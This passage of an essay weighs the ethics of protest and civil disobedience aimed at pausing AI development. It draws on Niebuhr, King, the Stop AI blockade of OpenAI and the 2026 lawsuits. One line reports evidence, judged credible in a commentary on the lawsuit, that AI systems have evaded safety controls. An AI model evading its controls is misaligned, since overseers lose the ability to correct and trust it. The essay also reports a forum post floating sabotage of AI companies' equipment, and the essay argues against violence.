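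Anthropic weakened its best-known commitment to pause. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, required it to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that version 3.0 removed this commitment on 24 February 2026, the same month that Anthropic raised $30 billion. The new version offered regular reports on risk and goals that the company itself called nonbinding. According to Memorandum, a newsletter, a much weaker commitment remained, under which Anthropic would pause only if it was at the frontier and faced a material risk of catastrophe.

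Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". He may be right that a lone pause would only change who led the race. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. Since then, its models had come much closer to the point at which it might have to stop, and a promise to stop gets harder to keep as that point approaches.

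This record fits the claim about cost fairly well. Developers have made concessions that cost them little, and Anthropic withdrew a promise when keeping it threatened to become expensive. The best evidence against the claim is Anthropic's refusal to give in to the Pentagon and the delay it reported in training a model, though nobody outside the company can yet say how much that delay cost.

### Whether protest moves opinion and law

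PauseAI wants to turn public worry into votes and parliamentary pressure, and eventually into a treaty. It does not expect a few hundred marchers to hurt a developer financially. Its British branch, PauseAI UK, points to an open letter of August 2025, in which some sixty politicians criticised Google DeepMind for not giving the government's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next model. PauseAI UK thinks the letter was at least part of the reason.

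The pressure may have led Google to make the change, though Google could already have planned it. The demand was specific, the politicians were people Google might need, and early access was a small concession, so the cost model would predict success. PauseAI UK later helped organise a parliamentary debate in December 2025, and the American group has trained volunteers to lobby Congress for a treaty with China. These efforts have given some politicians the arguments for a pause, but neither Britain nor the United States has passed a law requiring one.

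Sceptics can reply that developers have responded much more to events than to protesters. Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense", because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind about slowing down when the models changed. But an executive has little reason to credit protesters, even if they did influence him.

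Protest could also backfire by weakening the most cautious developer. A company that worries about safety is more likely to listen to protesters, so pressure may work best on that company and leave AI development to less cautious ones. This is a strong objection to demands that one company stop alone, but it hardly applies to campaigns for a law or for a pause that all the developers would begin together.

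The evidence on AI protests is still anecdotal. Researchers were able to compare lunch counters in 334 cities, but there are only a few leading AI developers, and the same news reaches all of them at once. Researchers could more easily measure opinion, for instance by surveying people near a march before and after it.

The movement's size is easier to track. PauseAI UK's organisers estimated in 2026 that attendance at their protests had been doubling about every seven months. It grew slightly faster than that between February and November, from some 300 marchers to around a thousand. The organisers hope that a million marchers will one day force a prime minister to negotiate. At the estimated rate, reaching that number would take almost six more years, but they expect a serious AI accident to speed up the growth. The surge of sign-ups in September 2026 gives some support to that expectation,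 though few of those people marched in November.

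## Whether the case for coercion by the disinherited applies to a pause on AI

If a million people march against AI in London, as PauseAI UK hopes, they may be able to force a government to act, but that leaves open whether they should. Niebuhr and King thought coercion needed a justification, and they wrote theirs for people whom the law kept poor and without votes.

Few writers have applied that justification to AI. *Reinhold Niebuhr*, which Edo Segal wrote with an AI model, applies the theologian's ideas to AI in general. *Why aren't we engaging in direct action*, a forum post, quotes King's line about creating a crisis and suggests pickets, roadblocks, occupations of AI companies' offices and even sabotage of their computing equipment. King's line was about nonviolent action, which rules out sabotage. The post borrows King's method but doesn't address whether AI protesters are in the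 position of the people he was defending.

### Hidden force, permitted methods and goodwill

Niebuhr's premise that an existing peace already depends on coercion is true of AI developers, but only in the sense that police protect them as they would any business. Police cleared Anthropic's lobby doors in November 2026, and they would have done the same for another company. In Birmingham, the police were enforcing the segregation that protesters opposed. A developer that exposes people to a danger is not coercing them on Nozick's analysis either, because it demands nothing from them, so if it wrongs them, it must do so by endangering them.

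The premise that nonviolence protects reason and goodwill applies more strongly to a pause on AI than it did in Alabama. The Birmingham movement needed merchants to serve and hire Black residents. People who want a pause need the developers' researchers to help check that everyone has stopped, and to work on safety in the meantime. One reply to the forum post warned that a blockade could make OpenAI's engineers hostile to safety efforts.

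Niebuhr's premise that only ill will is wrong in itself becomes dangerous when everyone's survival is at stake. If results decide what people may do, almost any act with a small chance of helping can seem justified. *You can't trust violence*, an essay written after the attack on Sam Altman's home, describes online critics who say that anyone who truly feared extinction would be bombing AI companies. Niebuhr would have answered that violence needs a convincing case that it will work, and there isn't one. Killing an executive would leave the company and its rivals in business and discredit the cause. But a frightened person can get that calculation wrong, so King's view that violent means corrupt the end is a safer rule for this movement than Niebuhr's.

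### Who is disinherited

Most of the protesters are not disinherited themselves. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the crowd at a San Francisco rally in March 2026 as mostly men and nearly all white. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) reports that AI researchers were among the protesters. Such people can generally vote, sue, publish and meet politicians, whereas a Black Alabamian who tried to register to vote in 1963 could lose a job or worse. Aitchison defends coercion as a substitute for political rights that people lack, but these protesters have those rights, even if they keep failing to persuade.

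The protesters could still be acting for others who are disinherited. Niebuhr would most readily have seen workers this way. Waging Nonviolence (2026) describes AI as a weapon of class war, with companies betting enormous sums on data centres at everyone else's expense. But a worker who loses a job to AI has a claim to an income, retraining or a share of the profits, and a company could meet those claims without pausing its training of more capable models.

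In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred argue that displaced workers could win an international ban on advanced AI research, because labour movements are much larger than the groups that worry about extinction. They fear that slow automation would let governments calm people with small concessions. So they suggest that, in the short run, people who want a ban might support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, because "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion."

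Sterri and Skjelbred admit that their plan is ethically dubious. They defend it on the grounds that businesses may normally replace workers with machines, since automation benefits almost everybody in the long run. That defence doesn't cover their plan, because the plan depends on the workers' misery, while an employer who automates to save money doesn't need them to suffer. They also acknowledge that the plan could be self-defeating if the public found out. King's volunteers, unlike these workers, knew the risks and had agreed to them, and they were fighting for their own freedom.

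People outside the countries where developers operate have a better claim to be disinherited. A farmer in Malawi would die in the same catastrophe as a Californian, but cannot vote for the Congress that could restrain OpenAI. In *Emergency action*, the philosopher Rupert Read makes a similar point about climate change and future generations, who cannot vote or speak up for themselves. King's complaint about Alabama's voter rolls applies fairly well to both groups.

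But neither group has asked anyone in San Francisco to block an AI developer's entrance on its behalf. British abolitionists also acted for people who had no vote, but the enslaved rebels in Jamaica had made clear what they wanted. The farmer in Malawi might want a pause, or might want cheap medical advice from a better AI model as soon as possible.

### Consent to a risk of death

Many protesters do not need to claim that they are poor or voteless, because they object to something that developers are doing to everyone. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, said the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads", according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has said that governments are letting private companies play Russian roulette with every human being, as Morgan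 reports. The argument behind both images goes roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death unless they consent or there is a justification they could reasonably accept.
2. AI developers are exposing everyone to such a risk.
3. People have not consented, and the developers have no such justification.
4. So the developers are wronging people now, even if the catastrophe never happens.

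Exposing someone to a risk can wrong them even if the harm never occurs. For example, someone who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger has wronged the stranger even if the gun doesn't fire.

People impose risks on one another all the time, however, as drivers do on pedestrians without asking their permission. If everyone's consent were necessary, one person could veto every car, every power station and also a pause on AI, since a pause carries risks too. Driving is acceptable because the risk is small, most people benefit, most adults may drive, and the law sets limits. AI also benefits many people, but a handful of companies decide how much risk to take, and the law limits them far less than it limits drivers.

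Collective consent is therefore a more plausible standard than individual consent. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2023) told a US Senate committee that "power is not self-justifying", and that power which significantly affects other people's welfare always needs social and political legitimation, for example through legislation. A more recent open letter is more specific, and calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Its signatories include five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

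This standard changes what protesters can demand. If the wrong is that companies decided for everyone, the remedy is a public decision, and the public could decide to let AI development continue. Someone who would keep blocking doors after a fair vote to continue is justifying the blockade by the danger of AI, not by the lack of consent. Irreplaceable's call for a freeze until the public and Congress have set rules fits the consent argument better than Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban.

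Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. The forum post cited a 2021 survey of 44 AI risk researchers, whose median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe was 32.5 per cent. But people who study a danger for a living are more likely than others to think it is large. Another forum participant pointed out that experts broadly agree that more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is bad, but have no similar agreement that AI could cause extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites critics who call the doomsday warnings a distraction from harm that AI is already doing.

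White Southerners also disputed that segregation was wrong, but anyone could check the facts by reading the signs on the doors, the electoral rolls or the school budgets. Honest people who want the same things disagree about what AI will do, and no one can settle that by checking present facts.

That uncertainty weakens the case for a particular remedy more than the case for consent. If engineers cannot agree whether a dam has a 1 or a 20 per cent chance of bursting, the people living below it still have a right to a say. Developers are badly placed to call the risk negligible after their own leaders compared it to pandemics and nuclear war. The warning in Anthropic's share prospectus is weaker evidence, because lawyers list even remote risks in such documents. So the consent argument does identify an injustice if the risk is anywhere near what those leaders have said.

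### Equal justice or safety

Niebuhr ranked equality above peace, but he did not say that safety ranks above peace too. A pause would protect rich and poor alike and leave them as unequal as before, so campaigners cannot simply use his ranking to justify coercion. People have more often cited safety as a reason to keep order, as the eight clergymen in Birmingham did against King when they warned that his marches could incite violence.

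Niebuhr also distrusted groups that equate their own aims with everyone's welfare. He had ruling groups in mind, but campaigners who speak for humanity should expect the same suspicion. *You can't trust violence* calls it "simply a fact" that AI poses unacceptable risks to everyone. A reader replied that "unacceptable" is a judgement, and that followers of dangerous ideologies also consider their core beliefs facts. The reader is right, because how much risk to accept is a choice for the people who would bear it, even if the likelihood of a catastrophe may be a question of fact.

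The best way to fit AI safety into Niebuhr's argument is to treat it as a question of unequal power. Niebuhr thought injustice came mainly from unequal power, and a few executives who choose a risk for eight billion people have a great deal of power. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher and one of Stop AI's leaders, told Morgan that "we have corporations running the world" and that she wanted people from every walk of life to stand up to billionaires. A struggle to take the decision about that risk away from the executives is, in a sense, a struggle for equality. But this argument, too, supports public control of AI and not necessarily a pause.

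### Whether legislatures and courts are too partial

Niebuhr's premise that no tribunal is impartial when its own order is under threat is only partly true of a pause on AI. Alabama's legislators did not suffer from segregation, and ending it threatened their hold on office, whereas an American senator would die in an AI catastrophe along with everyone else. Legislators do have reasons to favour the developers, including donations, tax revenue and the hope of military advantage, and people easily discount a danger that has not happened yet. This biases their judgment without making them the protesters' opponents.

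The courts have barely had a chance to show whether they are impartial. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund, asked a California court to halt advanced AI development at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, considers the evidence that AI systems have evaded safety controls credible but the claims about existential threats speculative. An impartial judge could take the same view.

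### The locked doors at OpenAI

Kaufmyn's own case shows how far King's argument about unjust laws applies. On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices and sat in front of it. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* reports that police told them they were on private property and could go on protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused. A jury later convicted Kaufmyn of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse.

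The trespass law meets all of King's tests for a just law. It degrades nobody, it binds OpenAI's executives as well as protesters, and Kaufmyn could vote for the legislators who make it. The police offered to let her protest on the sidewalk, so they were not using the law to silence her, as Birmingham's officials had used the permit rule against King.

Many lunch-counter protesters broke trespass laws too, but store owners were using those laws to keep Black customers from a service they offered to everyone else, and the students wanted to sit at the counter and eat. Stop AI objected to what happened inside OpenAI's offices and did not want to go in. It would have objected even if the company had welcomed visitors.

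Kaufmyn therefore broke a just law to protest something else. Philosophers call this indirect civil disobedience, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* reports that most scholars accept it. Stop AI could only use this kind, since no law requires anyone to build AI. But King's claim that no one is bound by an unjust law doesn't justify indirect disobedience, which needs a different defence. The obvious one is that it prevents a greater harm.

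Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to make that argument in court as a necessity defence. A judge had already quashed the subpoena that would have brought Altman to testify, and the jury convicted. The moral version of the defence has a weak point, because Kaufmyn could not expect a padlock to prevent a catastrophe, or even to delay OpenAI's work by much, whereas someone who breaks a window to rescue a child from a burning house can expect to save the child. At most, she could hope that people would hear about the protest.

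She did meet King's conditions of breaking the law openly and accepting the penalty. Before the trial she said she was "willing to accept the consequences", and she got 14 days in jail, of which she was expected to serve seven. Khan (2026) reports in *AI Safety Protester Jailed* that supporters call her the "Rosa Parks of AI Risk". The comparison fits her courage, but Parks was arrested under the segregation rules she was protesting.

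### Who would lose by a pause

The cotton spinners of Lancashire lost work because of a boycott aimed at an empire they did not run. If protesters won a pause on AI, it would likewise harm patients whose treatments arrived later, and it might harm poor people who would have gained most from cheaper expertise. Existing models would stay in use, so a pause would do less harm than a ban on AI, but people could still die as a result.

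Invented numbers give an idea of the trade. Suppose a one-year pause delays treatments that would have prevented a million deaths a year. It then costs a million lives. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cost about eight billion. Counting only people alive today, the pause saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than

1 million / 8 billion = 0.0125 percentage points

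If delay caused ten million deaths, a pause would have to cut the risk by 0.125 percentage points to save as many lives as the delay took. Anyone who thinks a pause would cut the risk by even one point should find the choice easy on these terms.

This sum depends on how much a pause would change the danger, so someone can believe that AI is very dangerous and still doubt that a pause would help. Opponents argue that a pause could increase the risk by making safety researchers test their ideas on weaker models and by driving the work underground or to countries with looser rules. If they are right, the patients' deaths would not make anyone safer.

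The patients also differ from the Lancashire spinners, who had little to gain from Indian independence, because a pause is meant to protect patients too. How much a patient gains from it depends on how long she would otherwise live. A woman with a year to live might sensibly accept a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe for a good chance of a cure. But she cannot accept that risk on behalf of a healthy child, nor can the child's parents accept the delay on her behalf. So the protesters' demand that developers obtain consent also applies to a pause.

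In *Environmental Activism and the Fairness of Costs Argument for Uncivil Disobedience*, Lai and Lim (2023) note that social movements often impose real burdens on people against their will, and try to justify this by appealing to fairness. Fairness is a good reason to burden a developer's shareholders, who profit from the risk, but a poor reason to burden the sick. Campaigners for a pause could reduce the unfairness by also demanding more public money for medical research, including research that uses existing models.

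### Whether the other side could use the same argument

Suppose Congress passes a pause, and cancer patients chain shut the doors of the agency that enforces it. They point out that the delay will kill some of them and that nobody asked for their consent. They consider the officials biased, since officials are blamed for accidents but rarely for cures that come late. They remain nonviolent and go quietly to jail. Anyone who defends Kaufmyn's blockade on the grounds that the people affected did not consent, the decision-makers are biased and the protesters are disciplined must also defend the patients' blockade.

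Supporters of a pause can reply that a delay, unlike extinction, can end. That is a serious difference for humanity, though not for a patient who dies during the delay. Their reply also depends on the risk being real and the pause reducing it, which the two sides dispute.

*You can't trust violence* brings up the people who bombed abortion clinics and said they were preventing murder. Others who also believe abortion is murder have blockaded clinics peacefully. Sincere belief does not distinguish them from people who blockade AI companies. A person who supports only the AI blockades needs some other reason that does not come down to being right.

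Developers could also try to justify coercion with this argument. A company might threaten to withdraw its models from any country that passed a pause, including hospitals that had come to depend on them. This would be nonviolent noncooperation, and far more powerful than a padlock. Niebuhr's argument would not justify it, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is not disinherited. Campaigners who instead justify coercion by the disaster they hope to prevent cannot make this objection, because the company can say that it is preventing disasters too, by curing diseases or by keeping a dictatorship from building the technology first.

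A fair rule is to use only methods one would tolerate from opponents. Most people can accept marches, boycotts and resignations from either side, partly because these have little effect unless many people willingly take part. Long blockades fare badly under this rule because, if both sides used them, the outcome would depend on which side could block more entrances.

### Legislation, civil disobedience and lawful pressure

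There is a good case for letting legislatures decide whether to pause AI. A legislature can hear from patients as well as people who fear extinction, it can bind every developer in its country, and voters can remove it. A thousand marchers have no comparable claim to speak for the public.

But if protesters stay at home, legislators will still face pressure from the developers' lobbyists. *The current AI strategic landscape*, written by a campaigner for economic equality and lower emissions, places the people and the experts on one side and corporations and government on the other, and doubts there is time for a slow struggle. A reader commenting on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* asks, "And when the Law refuses to act?" Leaving everything to elections also gives no say to people who cannot vote in them, such as the farmer in Malawi.

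The case for civil disobedience rests mostly on urgency. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* argues that governments would rush to produce a plan if a meteor had a 10 per cent chance of destroying all life, and that petitions and open letters about AI may not be enough. Philosophers have argued similarly about the climate. Bamford, in *Can Climate Civil Disobedience be Justified?*, thinks climate protesters may break the law because governments are not doing all they reasonably can. Read adds that conventional methods have already failed.

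Campaigners for a pause can say this less confidently. They have been organising only since 2023, and the lawsuit against the developers is a few weeks old. But if the danger is a few years away, it would be absurd to ask for decades of failed petitions first. A short, open obstruction also burdens other people very little. The philosophers who would permit limited coercion to get a neglected issue discussed could have accepted Kaufmyn's padlock in early 2025, but the issue is much less neglected now. By August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders had urged three developers to pause, and more than 13,000 researchers and technology workers had called for international coordination to slow frontier AI, according to Khan.

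Courts have little sympathy for protesters who want to force a decision as well as a discussion. In *Sentence R v Daniel Knorr and others* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025), a judge told four climate activists who had conspired to disrupt a major airport that they were "dissatisfied with the issue being dealt with by lawful democratic means". King could have answered that Alabama gave Black citizens no such means, but most AI protesters cannot say the same about themselves.

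Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI for decades, is one of the most prominent people who expect AI to kill everyone. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues for stopping it by law. He accepts that laws rest on force, but distinguishes the state's predictable use of force from violence by individuals. His position makes practical sense even for people who already reject violence, because a treaty could stop every AI company, while a blockade stops only one for a morning.

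Lawful campaigning also reduces a problem that the forum participants call the unilateralist's curse. If a hundred activists separately consider a blockade and ninety-nine decide it would do more harm than good, the one who disagrees can still go ahead, and the result affects everyone in the movement. A boycott, by contrast, has an effect only if many people agree to join it.

Lawful pressure can still be coercive in Niebuhr's sense. But customers who cancel their subscriptions and researchers who refuse to train the next model don't have to show that they are disinherited or that any law is unjust, though they do owe the patients an answer.
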